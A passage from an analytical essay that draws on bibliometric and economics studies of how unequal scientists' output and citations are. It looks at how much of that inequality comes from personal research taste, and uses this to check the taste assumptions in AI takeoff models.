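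### Citations

A count of papers gives a trivial paper the same weight as a major discovery. Researchers usually correct for this by counting citations, the references later papers make to earlier ones, although citations measure attention as well as quality.

Citations are very unequal even between papers in the same field. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) found that fields differ greatly in how often an average paper is cited, but that their citation distributions coincide once each paper's citations are divided by its field's average. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) tested this on a larger scale and found that many fields did have similar distributions, with quite a few exceptions.

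A common lognormal curve describes how citations are distributed in different fields, once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011) uses 1.3 as a typical value of σ², which makes σ about 1.14. With that value, the one-in-a-thousand paper has about 34 times as many citations as the median paper. In a field that averages 10 citations per paper, the median paper has about 5 and the one-in-a-thousand paper about 177. About 72% of papers fall below the average.

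This ratio is between papers and does not carry over to people. Suppose every researcher wrote 50 papers, each with citations drawn at random from this curve. Good and bad luck would largely cancel out, and the one-in-a-thousand researcher would have only about twice the median researcher's citations.

Real researchers differ far more than that. *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) examined scientists' accumulated citations. The data cover about 4 million authors and 26 million articles from 2000 to 2015, in 118 natural and medical science disciplines, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*. The share of all citations going to the most cited 1% of scientists rose from 14% to 21% over the period. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of citations and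 close to 1 if one person has nearly all of them, rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

If citations per scientist are lognormal, we can calculate σ from either the top 1%'s share or the Gini coefficient. The top 1%'s share gives a σ of 1.25 in 2000 and 1.52 in 2015, and the Gini coefficient gives 1.32 and 1.47. These estimates are fairly close, which suggests that a lognormal is a reasonable description. The increase in σ implies that the top-to-median ratio rose from about 50 or 60 to about 100 in fifteen years.

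The best scientists' judgement is unlikely to have improved that much relative to everyone else's in so short a time. Nielsen and Andersen observe that collaboration grew over the same period, and that the most cited scientists added more co-authored papers than others did. Because changes in collaboration can nearly double this measure, it is a poor guide to the absolute size of differences in taste.

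### Lognormal or power law

The choice between Lotka's power law and Shockley's lognormal matters most for very rare researchers. If the one-in-a-thousand researcher produces ten times as much as the median, the one-in-a-million researcher produces 20 times as much as the median under an exponential distribution and 35 times as much under a lognormal. The multiple is over 300 if the top end follows a power law in which the number of people above a given level of output falls to a quarter each time that level doubles. Under Lotka's law, in which that number only halves with each doubling, the one-in-a-million researcher would produce 10,000 times as much as the median.

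Management researchers had a long argument about how unequal output is. In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis examined 198 samples covering more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law fitted about 94% of the samples better than a bell curve did. They concluded that a small elite produces much of the output in many occupations, and that employers who assume a bell curve misunderstand their own staff.

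Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the distribution of job performance*, replied that much of the skew came from the choice of measure. Counting papers in leading journals or nominations for awards leaves out nearly all ordinary work, so most people score zero or one however well they perform. The objection also applies to Lotka, and less strongly to Shockley, because he knew how many people had published nothing.

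The comparison with a bell curve was also a weak test of the power law, because almost any lopsided curve fits lopsided data better than a symmetrical one does. Aguinis later addressed this with Joo and Bradley in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, which tests four types of output distribution against one another: pure power laws, lognormals, curves with an exponential tail, and roughly symmetrical curves. An exponential tail was the most likely shape in 75% of their 229 samples, which covered many occupations.

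They associate each type of distribution with a different process. A lognormal arises when people gain in proportion to what they already have, so early differences grow. An exponential tail arises when people add output in more even steps, some faster than others. In a purely exponential distribution, the top-to-median ratio is always 10, regardless of the profession's overall productivity.

The lognormal still has good support as a description of scientists' career output. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) compares several curves for researchers' total publications and finds that the lognormal fits best overall. Inequality in publications also increased with career age in the natural sciences, engineering and health sciences, so the ratio would be larger for a group of senior researchers than for the same people early in their careers.

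A pure power law seems to fit papers per person worst of the candidate distributions, since even Lotka's data on chemists deviate from it. The lognormal used in the takeoff models is reasonable within the human range, but it would overstate the abilities of the very best researchers if the top of the taste distribution resembles Zener's curve.

### Researchers in AI

Figures for AI researchers resemble those for other scientists. Ahmad and colleagues analysed 9,734 papers on artificial intelligence from 2008 to 2017 in the Web of Science database. They concluded that Lotka's inverse-square law held, but their fitted exponent of 2.84 implies a ratio of about 27, a small fraction of what the inverse-square law gives. They searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which must have missed many papers by authors who described their work as machine learning or computer vision, and so probably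 made prolific authors look less prolific.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) uses the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The median in five AI subfields is about 10, and few researchers reach 50. Total citations rise roughly with the square of the h-index, so a researcher at 50 would typically have about 25 times as many citations as one at 10.

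Totals for a single conference can be just as lopsided. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 25 and 24 papers for the two most frequent author names at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and 15 for the next. Some of these totals may combine papers by several people with the same name. If not, the author presumably supervised most of the papers, since nobody can personally carry out 25 research projects in a year.

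Output has recently become more unequal among computer scientists, mostly because of growth in the low-output group rather than changes among the best researchers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) divides credit for each paper equally among its authors. By this measure, inequality rose between 2021 and 2025 while average output barely changed. The low-output group grew among both newcomers and established authors, and by 2025, 90% of it consisted of people with a single paper that had at least five authors. Larger teams bring in more people who make one small contribution, which lowers the median and so raises the ratio of top to median output even if the top researchers' output stays the same.

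Among nearly 49,000 computer scientists who kept publishing, some who had been prolific later fell in the rankings and some who had published little rose. A ranking from one period is therefore an imperfect measure of lasting ability.

### The ratios side by side

Every count in the table below has a wider spread than the takeoff models assume for taste. The models' ratio is still compatible with all of these counts if most of the inequality comes from something other than taste. When independent factors multiply, their σ² values add, so a taste σ of 0.42 would account for 28% of the variance in log output at Los Alamos (0.42²/0.80²) and about 8% among Lotka's chemists under the curve with a cutoff.

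Los Alamos is the closest match to an AI company because everyone there worked for the same employer and the count included people who published nothing. For distributions that are not lognormal, σ is the σ of a lognormal with the same ratio.

| Measure | Population | Time span | Top-to-median ratio | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste, as assumed in the AI Futures Model | Researchers at an AI company | – | 3.7–4 | 0.42–0.45 |
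| Papers, Shockley's data with the curve from Zener | 161 staff at Los Alamos | 4 years | 12 | 0.80 |
| Papers on AI, Ahmad and colleagues | Authors in Web of Science | 10 years | 27 | 1.07 |
| Citations per paper, typical lognormal | Papers in one field, not people | – | 34 | 1.14 |
| Outstanding contributions, Lotka | 1,325 physicists | All years to 1900 | at most 48 | at most 1.25 |
| Citations per scientist, Nielsen and Andersen | Authors in 118 disciplines | Accumulated by 2000 | 47–59 | 1.25–1.32 |
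| Citations per scientist, Nielsen and Andersen | Authors in 118 disciplines | Accumulated by 2015 | 93–110 | 1.47–1.52 |
| Papers, power law with cutoff, Smolinsky | 6,891 chemists | 10 years | 90 | 1.46 |
| Papers, Lotka's law without a cutoff | 6,891 chemists | 10 years | 600 | 2.07 |

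## How much of the inequality comes from the researcher

Some studies try to separate a researcher's ability from luck, resources and reputation by following people through their careers and looking for what stays the same from one paper to the next. Others measure what happens after an event, such as a prize or a new job, changes one thing about a researcher's situation.

### A personal factor times a random draw

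Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, followed 2,887 physicists who had been publishing for at least 20 years. They counted each paper's citations in the ten years after publication. A physicist's most-cited paper by this measure was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between.

Sinatra and colleagues shuffled each career, keeping the publication dates but randomly reassigning the citation counts among its papers. The shuffled careers looked just like the real ones. Physicists tend to publish their biggest success in their first 20 years, but the timing of their papers fully explains this. Sinatra and colleagues call this random order of citation counts within a career the random-impact rule.

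Sinatra and colleagues first tried to explain the rule with a model in which every paper drew its citations from the same distribution and scientists differed only in how many papers they wrote. The model failed because very successful papers came mostly from people whose other papers also did well.

They therefore added a personal factor, Q:

citations of a paper = Q × p

Each scientist has one value of Q for a whole career. The other term, p, is a fresh random draw for each paper, from a distribution that is the same for everybody. To estimate a physicist's Q, take the natural logarithm of each paper's citations, average these logarithms, subtract the average logarithm of p (0.92), and turn the result back into an ordinary number:

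Q = e^(average of ln citations − 0.92)

Averaging logarithms keeps one famous paper from dominating the estimate. Three of the physicists had each written about 100 papers, and their values of Q were 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. With the same luck, a paper by the first would get nearly seven times as many citations as a paper by the third.

In this model, writing more papers does little to make up for a low Q. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before the best can be expected to reach 30 citations. With a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers should reach about 250. Writing twice as many papers adds 7 citations to the low-Q scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the high-Q scientist's.

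In the model, luck (p) has a variance of 0.93 on the logarithmic scale and Q has a variance of 0.21, so luck accounts for 82% of the differences between single papers and Q for 18%. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over a career. By a rough calculation from the same figures, luck accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in career citations. Of the remaining variance, 29% comes from Q, 46% from the number of papers, and 25% from the tendency of scientists with a high Q to write more papers.

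A variance of 0.21 means a log spread (σ) of 0.46, which gives a top-to-median ratio of 4.1. This is close to the AI Futures Model's assumption of between 3.7 and 4 for research taste.

### What goes into Q

The similarity is less impressive because Q includes everything that follows a scientist from paper to paper, not just taste. Sinatra told Northeastern University that Q "is not a measure of the quality of a scientist" but describes how the scientific community perceives someone's output. It may reflect where the person studied and worked, and even their gender. The research team checked career length, decade, discipline and collaborators but found no simple explanation for why Q differs between scientists, and they had no data on grants or awards.

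Taste is part of Q. Sinatra and colleagues describe scientists as picking projects at random and then improving them by a factor of Q, but the arithmetic also works if Q includes skill at choosing projects. A physicist who regularly chose problems with twice the potential would have twice the citations on a typical paper, and so twice the Q. A single inspired choice would count as luck. But a physicist who wrote unusually clear papers, or worked in a subfield where papers tend to get more citations, could also have twice the Q without better taste.

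The ratio of 4.1 may also understate how much people differ, because the sample includes only people who had lasted 20 years in physics. Those who left early had written few papers.

Q seems to change little over a career. Sinatra and colleagues compared Q in the first and second halves of 823 physicists' careers, and for 95% of them the difference was within the range expected from chance. This counts against the view that researchers acquire taste through experience. However, with 25 papers in each half, luck alone could easily make one half look 1.7 times as good as the other, so an individual physicist could improve considerably without the test detecting it.

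*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) later found that the random-impact rule also holds in other creative fields, and that a model with Q again fits the data better than luck alone. According to *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), Q explains differences between people but misses periods within a career when someone does unusually well. Q would then be an average over good and bad periods.

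The random-impact rule also has exceptions. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that tenure-track faculty's most-cited papers were not randomly timed within the 11 years studied, although the rule held in broader comparison groups. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) measured innovation with a disruption score instead of citations. It found that the peak year was not random either among physicists and computer scientists with careers of at least 20 years. Incentives and career stage therefore seem to affect some kinds of success that the original model treats as luck.

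A more basic criticism is that differences in ability may not be needed to explain the data. Misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. An older model of random copying could not produce people who repeatedly write highly cited papers, but *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that an improved version could. A good fit to citation data is therefore not enough to tell whether repeated success comes from lasting skill or lasting popularity.

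### What a prize does to old papers

Cumulative advantage means that early success brings recognition and resources, which cause further success. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1968 and called the part that concerns recognition the Matthew effect. His example was the French Academy, which has only 40 seats. Someone who just misses election may be as good as the last person elected but doesn't get the same fame. Fame can then attract money and good students, which improve the quality of a researcher's later work as well as its reputation.

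*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) isolated the effect of fame by studying scientists who had been appointed as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious honour from a large private funder of medical research. It counted new citations to papers they had published before their appointment. The money and staff that came with the honour could not have improved those papers, so any extra citations had to come from the change in status.

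Azoulay and colleagues compared the winners' papers with very similar papers by close contenders who had not won. They paired papers that had followed almost the same citation trend before the appointment, because a committee may well choose people whose work is already attracting more attention. When they controlled only for the quality of the scientist, the appointment seemed to have a fairly large effect. Most of that effect reflected differences between the papers, and it fell a good deal when they compared near-identical ones.

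*How the ‘Matthew Effect’ helps some scientific papers gain popularity* (MIT News) puts the remaining effect at 12% more citations. The boost was short-lived. It was larger for papers whose quality was hard to judge, such as those in minor journals or new areas of science, and for winners who had been less well known.

An increase of 12% is small compared with the differences between scientists. Producing a ratio of 3.7 would take between eleven and twelve such increases, compounded. But the winners were already successful when they got the honour, and the study deliberately left out the better students and equipment that fame brings. It shows that reputation alone adds little for people near the top, but the effect of resources needs separate evidence.

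### Where a scientist works

Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, studied 2,453 computer scientists in their first academic jobs at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They formed two sets of matched pairs to find out whether the place of training or the place of work mattered more.

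In 194 pairs of researchers, both had similarly prestigious training and similar output before they were hired, but one got a job at a more prestigious university. That person published on average 5.1 more papers than the other over the next five years. In another 359 pairs, the jobs were equally prestigious but one person had more prestigious training. That training made no detectable difference to the number of papers, although it did bring more citations.

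Way and colleagues also tested whether prestigious departments hire people who are already more productive, and found that they do, but only slightly. For every ten places higher in the prestige ranking, new staff had published 0.28 more papers in the five years before they started. Hiring committees may still have seen promise that publication records don't show, for instance in letters of recommendation. The person with the better job published more in only 57% of the pairs, so the benefit of a better job was far from uniform.

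Prestigious universities seem to raise output mainly through extra staff. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, combined records for 78,802 academics at 262 American universities with figures on the students and junior researchers in each department. Academics at the most prestigious universities published about twice as much as those at the least prestigious. The top tenth of universities also had 4.2 times as many funded junior researchers per academic as the bottom tenth, and 8.2 times as many in biology.

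Zhang and colleagues divided each academic's papers into those written with members of their research group and all others. Academics wrote 1.92 papers a year in subjects where they usually publish with their groups, compared with 1.05 in other subjects. Without the group papers, the figures were nearly the same, at 0.74 and 0.78. Groups of the same size also produced about as many papers at less prestigious universities as at more prestigious ones.

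People who changed jobs provide a further check. Zhang and colleagues compared similar mid-career academics, some of whom moved to places with more funded staff and some to places with less. Three to four years later, those who moved to better-staffed places had 0.9 more group members on average.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater skill or insight is not why elite researchers dominate. Their data cannot establish this, because a count of papers does not measure how good the ideas in them were. The number of papers written without group members also rose with prestige, by 0.04 papers a year for each tenth of the ranking, compared with 0.06 for group papers. By these figures, extra staff explains about 60% of the advantage in output.

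A twofold gap between the best and worst universities is also small compared with the differences among individuals. Suppose typical output rises steadily across ten equal groups of universities, with the top group publishing twice as much as the bottom one. The log spread across universities would then be 0.22. If the log spread among all researchers is 1.0, the university accounts for only 5% of the variance, and most of the inequality is between people in similar departments. Some of those people have much larger research groups than others, so the effect of staffing could be far greater than 5%.

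### How much moves with the scientist

Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Where Discovery Happens*, studied more than 19,000 life scientists who had changed institutions. They measured output by counting papers in fifteen journals, weighted by citations. After a move, the scientists' output changed by 50% to 60% of the difference in average output between their old and new institutions. It would have changed by the full difference if output depended only on the institution, and not at all if it depended only on the scientist.

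This estimate covers only the differences between institutions' averages, which are much smaller than the differences between people, so it doesn't mean that the institution causes half of all inequality between scientists. Average output varies about fourfold even among the 50 institutions with the most productive scientists. If half to 60% of that gap on a logarithmic scale is caused by the institution, working at the best of the 50 rather than the worst multiplies a scientist's output by 2 to 2.3.

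Much of this institutional effect comes from colleagues. Chandra and Xu attribute about two-thirds of it to the presence of star researchers, defined as the top 5% at each institution. Lerner and co-authors, whom they cite, estimated that university-level factors explain only a fifth of the variation between universities in research that patents later cite.

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) found that, after removing each person's earlier trend, changing jobs had close to zero effect on papers, citations and the rate of papers in the most-cited 1%. The adjustment matters because junior academics who move are often already increasing their output each year before they do, so their later output may be higher for reasons unrelated to the move. However, the estimates group people by academic rank, so gains from moving up could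 cancel losses from moving down. Projecting a young academic's rapid early growth forward may also set too high a standard for later years.

### Inventors and firms

For comparing AI researchers, evidence from companies is more relevant than evidence from universities. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much of the variation in inventors' output comes from the inventor and how much from the firm. According to NYU Stern, the study used 37 years of American patents by over 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies. It found that what inventors bring with them is 5 to 10 times as important as what the firm provides, so inventors would account for 83% to 91% of the variation that the two explain.

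Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues explain differences between individual inventors, whereas Chandra and Xu's research on universities explains differences between institutional averages. Despite the apparent contradiction, both sets of results are compatible with small employer effects and large personal ones.

Like Q, the inventor's part includes every advantage that an inventor takes from one job to the next, not just judgement. An engineer who works on products that generate many patents will probably work on similar products at the next company, and a well-known engineer may always get a large team.

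In *Inventor Returns and Mobility*, Harhoff, Heller and Momtaz (2024) found that in Germany the firm and the industry explain more than half of the variation in what inventors earn from their inventions. The same invention can apparently earn its inventor much more at one firm than at another, so pay is an unreliable guide to personal productivity when comparing inventors at different firms.

### Researchers with equal resources

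More funding produces more papers, but less than proportionally. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* estimates that a grant 10% larger yields about 4% more publications if the scientist's other grants stay the same. At that rate, a grant ten times as large would yield 2.7 times as many publications. The twelvefold ratio at Los Alamos would require a grant more than 300 times as large, so funding alone is unlikely to explain gaps of that size.

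*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) comes closest to estimating how much researchers would differ if they all had the same funding and time. It uses a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The reasoning is that someone who can do a lot with an extra dollar or hour should be willing to pay more for it. The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

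Bertolotti and colleagues used these answers and each professor's salary, budget and working hours to calculate how much research each one expects to produce from the same inputs. Within broad fields, the professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. After adjusting for narrower fields and other characteristics, the gap was still 29-fold.

In a lognormal distribution, the 90th percentile is 2.56 standard deviations above the 10th on the log scale. A 29-fold gap between them therefore implies a log standard deviation of 1.31 and a top-to-median ratio of 58, far above the 3.7 for taste. Equalising resources does not seem to make scientists nearly equal in productivity.

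The true differences are probably smaller. The survey measured what professors believe about their own productivity, and a professor who overrates their own research would also give up too much salary for funding. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody gave up any salary. Bertolotti and colleagues describe their results as plausible upper bounds. They also cannot distinguish lasting ability from advantages a researcher built up over time. Still, the beliefs have some basis, because professors with higher estimates did publish more and receive more citations.

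Even if the estimate is right, productivity with equal resources depends not only on taste but also on speed, technical skill, writing and the ability to manage a group. If taste has a log spread of 0.42, it accounts for about 10% of the variance in this kind of productivity.

### How large a share taste needs

We can calculate a top-to-median ratio for taste from the spread in output and the share of that spread that comes from taste. If we model a researcher's output as taste multiplied by everything else, and the two are independent, the variance of log output is the variance of log taste plus the variance of the log of everything else.

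Suppose the log spread of output is 1.0, which makes its variance 1.0 too. A taste ratio of 3.7 means a log spread of 0.42 and a variance of 0.18 (0.42²), or 18% of the total. The other 82% can come from luck, staff, money, fame and skills other than taste.

The table shows the taste ratio for other shares. It also gives results for a log spread of 0.8, as at Los Alamos, and 1.5, as in recent data on citations per scientist. The last column gives b, the time each doubling of research speed takes relative to the one before, using the AI Futures Model's median case and a log spread of 1.0.

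| Share of variance from taste | Taste ratio, log spread of output 0.8 | Taste ratio, log spread 1.0 | Taste ratio, log spread 1.5 | b, for log spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 18% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 8.9 | 26 | 0.8 |

The ratio of the best researchers' taste to the median's depends on the square root of taste's share of the inequality, so taste can differ a good deal between people even if it is a minor cause of inequality. With a log spread of 1.0, a share of only 5% leaves the best researchers with twice the median's taste. Takeoff is much more sensitive to the share. At 5%, each doubling takes more than twice as long as the last, while at 50% doublings get shorter. The tipping point is a share of 28%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 5.2.

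No study has directly measured the share due to taste, but we can estimate it roughly by taking the personal part of the variance and estimating how much of that is taste. Bertolotti and colleagues attribute 46% of the variance in scientists' output to personal productivity, or 80% if they ignore the correlation between productivity and resources. In the Q model, Q alone, apart from luck, contributes 29% of the variance in career citations. Three of the eight items on Shockley's list of what it takes to publish a paper are clearly taste, so if all eight matter equally, taste makes up three-eighths of the personal part.

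Under those assumptions, taste accounts for 11% of the total variance using Q, 17% using the 46% figure, and 30% using the 80% figure. With a log spread of 1.0, the corresponding ratios are 2.8, 3.6 and 5.4. Both the takeoff models' figure and the tipping point are well within this range. The three-eighths figure is also only a convenient guess, since nobody has shown that Shockley's items matter equally.

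### When advantages go together

The calculation assumed that people with better taste do not also have more of the other things that raise productivity. Cumulative advantage suggests that they do, and several studies support this. In a revised version of *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, Chandra and Xu find a correlation of 0.3 between scientists' own productivity and how much their institutions add to it. The variances that Sinatra and colleagues report imply a similar correlation, 0.34, between a physicist's Q and number of papers.

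Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues found the opposite in companies, where highly talented inventors tend to work at firms that contribute less to invention. Negative correlations like this can be spurious, because when few people change employers, a study that overestimates the contribution of a firm's people will underestimate the contribution of the firm itself. Chandra and Xu found their positive correlation after correcting for this problem.

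The evidence from Bertolotti and colleagues is hard to interpret. They conclude that more productive researchers obtain more resources, but in their formula, the fall from 80% to 46% requires productivity to be negatively related to the combined contribution of funding and time. The conflict may arise because researchers differ in how much they depend on money rather than time.

A correlation matters because of how researchers would measure taste's share. Suppose somebody scored scientists' taste and found that the scores explained 18% of the variance in their output. Some of that 18% would come from the larger groups and better jobs that people with good taste also had. If ρ is the correlation between taste and everything else, and log output has a variance of 1.0, the measured share is

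share = (σ of taste + ρ × σ of everything else)²

If taste and conditions are uncorrelated, a measured share of 18% gives the familiar ratio of 3.7. With a correlation of 0.3, the log spread of taste falls to 0.14 and the ratio to 1.5. At that correlation, taste would seem to explain 9% of the variance even if it had no effect on output. With a correlation of −0.3, good researchers would be succeeding despite worse conditions, and the same 18% would imply a ratio of 9.

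The independence assumption is therefore at least as important as the choice between 5% and 50%. For universities, a positive correlation seems more likely, in which case simple comparisons between successful and unsuccessful academics exaggerate differences in taste. The same would be true inside an AI company if managers gave more experiment compute to people whose earlier experiments had worked. The extra compute would contribute to their later successes, but colleagues could easily attribute those successes entirely to taste.

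## What happens when leading scientists die or leave

Another way to judge how much a leading scientist matters is to look at other people's research after the scientist dies or leaves. If the scientist's judgement had been guiding collaborators or a whole field, their work should suffer, but it should soon recover if somebody else could have done the same job.

### Deaths as natural experiments

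People who work with star scientists publish more than people who don't, but this doesn't show that the stars help them, because good researchers choose one another as collaborators and a new laboratory can raise the output of everyone in it. Economists therefore study sudden deaths, such as fatal car accidents, which end collaborations for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going.

The survivors' output might have changed anyway, since scientists publish more at some ages than at others and the number of journals keeps growing. To allow for this, economists pair each survivor with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator is still alive, and compare how both scientists' output changes after the year of the death. If the survivors go from 10 papers a year to 9 while the comparison group goes from 10 to 9.8, the death accounts for a loss of about 8% (1 − 9/9.8) rather than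 10%.

Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same path if nobody had died. Nobody can observe that, but it is more believable if the two groups moved together in the years before the death.

### Coauthors of star biologists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that a star scientist's sudden death causes a lasting 5% to 8% drop in coauthors' output. The study started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, who qualified through funding, citations, patents, membership of the National Academy of Sciences or early promise. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. These 112 had written an average of 139 papers and had an average of 47 coauthors on the staff of American medical schools.

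Azoulay and colleagues matched 96% of the 5,267 coauthors with comparison scientists, based on career age, past output, collaboration history and the star's citations. They gave more weight to papers in journals with more citations per article. By this measure, a star's death reduced coauthors' output by 8.2%, or by 5.3% when papers written with the star were excluded. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output did not recover. As a check, they assigned invented death dates to the comparison group's stars and found no effect.

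Most of these collaborations were no longer active. On average, nine years had passed since the last joint paper, so losing help on current projects cannot explain much of the decline. Losing access to money did not seem to matter either. Some stars had sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and their coauthors saw no larger decline than the coauthors of other stars.

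The output of highly cited stars' coauthors fell by about 11%, compared with 3% for coauthors of other stars, though this difference could be due to chance. Coauthors who worked on topics closest to the star's lost about 17%, compared with 6% for the rest. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, but they could not rule out other explanations, such as the loss of the star's influence with journal editors.

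A 5.3% loss for each of 47 coauthors adds up to the output of 2.5 average coauthors, while the star had written only about 1.6 times as many papers as an average coauthor. This overstates the total loss, because a paper by several of the coauthors counts once for each of them. Even so, the star's effect on other people's research may have been of the same order as the star's own output.

### The death of an ordinary partner

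A fall in output after a star's death is evidence of special ability only if it is larger than the fall after anyone else's death. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) provides a baseline for typical inventors. The study linked patent and tax records for American inventors from 1996 to 2012 and identified 4,714 who had died at 60 or younger.

Jaravel and colleagues matched each inventor who died with a living inventor of the same age who had the same number of patent applications. They then compared the two groups' collaborators, about 14,000 in one group and 13,000 in the other. Eight years after the death, the deceased inventors' collaborators earned 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations.

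Most of the loss was in patents that the two inventors could have produced together. The loss was larger for pairs who had collaborated extensively. Jaravel and colleagues found that disruption to the firm did not explain it. They argue that inventors gradually learn how to work with a particular person, and have to start again with someone new.

That experience is valuable, but it isn't research taste. If losing an ordinary partner causes a 15% decline, much of the decline after a star's death could come from the broken partnership rather than the loss of the star's better judgement. The two results are not directly comparable, since most of the star biologists' collaborations had been dormant for years. Separating the effects requires comparing the loss of stars with the loss of ordinary scientists in the same field.

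### Helpful stars and lone wolves

Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, makes that comparison for 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008. Oettl classed immunologists as highly productive if they had ever been in a year's top 5% for both citations and papers weighted by journal, and as helpful if they had ever been in a year's top 20% for how often other people thanked them in *The Journal of Immunology*.

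The deaths of scientists who were both productive and helpful reduced the quality of their coauthors' output by 16% more than the deaths of scientists who were neither. For helpful scientists of average productivity, the figure was 14%. But when productive scientists without a record of helping others died, their coauthors fared no differently from the coauthors of ordinary scientists. Oettl calls these scientists "lone wolves". There were no such effects on the number of papers the coauthors published.

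The result for lone wolves depends on only 17 people. They were also less eminent than the productive scientists who helped others, averaging about 2,100 citations compared with 4,900. But eminence alone can't explain the pattern, because the helpful scientists of average productivity had fewer than 1,000 citations, yet their coauthors lost almost as much as those of the most eminent group.

Scientists whom colleagues had thanked for criticism and advice left a bigger gap than those who had supplied materials or technical assistance. Advising on ideas is close to applying research taste to someone else's project. Oettl's results suggest that this judgement is valuable and hard to replace, but that a researcher's own papers and citations are a poor guide to who provides it. Some acknowledgements may be polite gestures to powerful people, which would make them a weaker sign of good advice than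 they appear.

### Colleagues in the same department

In April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, which included most professors. Within two years, universities had dismissed 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians. Albert Einstein, John von Neumann and the Nobel prizewinners James Franck and Fritz Haber were among those who lost their posts or resigned. Some departments lost many of their best scientists and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the research of those who stayed.

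Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed scientists at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no effect of departures on the productivity of colleagues who remained in the same department, even when the departing scientists were outstanding. A 2009 draft of the paper also found no effect within narrower groups, for instance when comparing theoretical physicists only with other theoretical physicists in their department.

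According to the draft, losing a coauthor of average quality did reduce a scientist's productivity, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and losing a better one reduced it more. Only scientists who had written with the dismissed person in the previous four years saw a decline.

The departments did much worse than the individuals who stayed. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the dismissals with wartime bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists persistently reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment temporarily reduced it by 0.05. Dismissing stars did the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. A department can therefore be permanently worse off even if no remaining member becomes less productive.

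### Newcomers to the star's field

Azoulay's results were quite different when he studied whole fields instead of coauthors. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 star life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003. The title refers to Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. About half of the stars died after a long illness, but the main results were similar for sudden deaths.

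Azoulay and colleagues built each field around a paper that the star had led in the last five years of life. A program at PubMed, a database of medical research, then found related papers by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had led 12 papers in his last five years, so he had 12 small fields. For one of them, a 1998 *Science* paper on how yeast forms spores, the program found 72 related papers.

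To find comparison fields, they looked for papers of the same age in the same journal, with a similar number of authors and citations, written by living stars of about the same age. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson, who had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. They compared 3,076 fields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not.

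After the star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in these fields and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, an increase that could be due to chance. These figures leave out the star's own papers. The 8.6% figure may be slightly too low, because the records did not identify collaborators in companies or foreign universities, so their papers counted as the work of non-collaborators.

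The extra papers were unusually influential. The table shows how the number of papers by outsiders changed, grouped by each paper's citation rank among all papers from the same year.

| Citation rank | Change in papers by outsiders |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

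The changes in the bottom three rows are statistically distinguishable from zero, but those in the top three are not. Outsiders worked on questions central to the field but used ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited no earlier work in the field rose by 14%, while the number that did cite it showed no increase. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the field while the star was alive, rather than from the star's established rivals.

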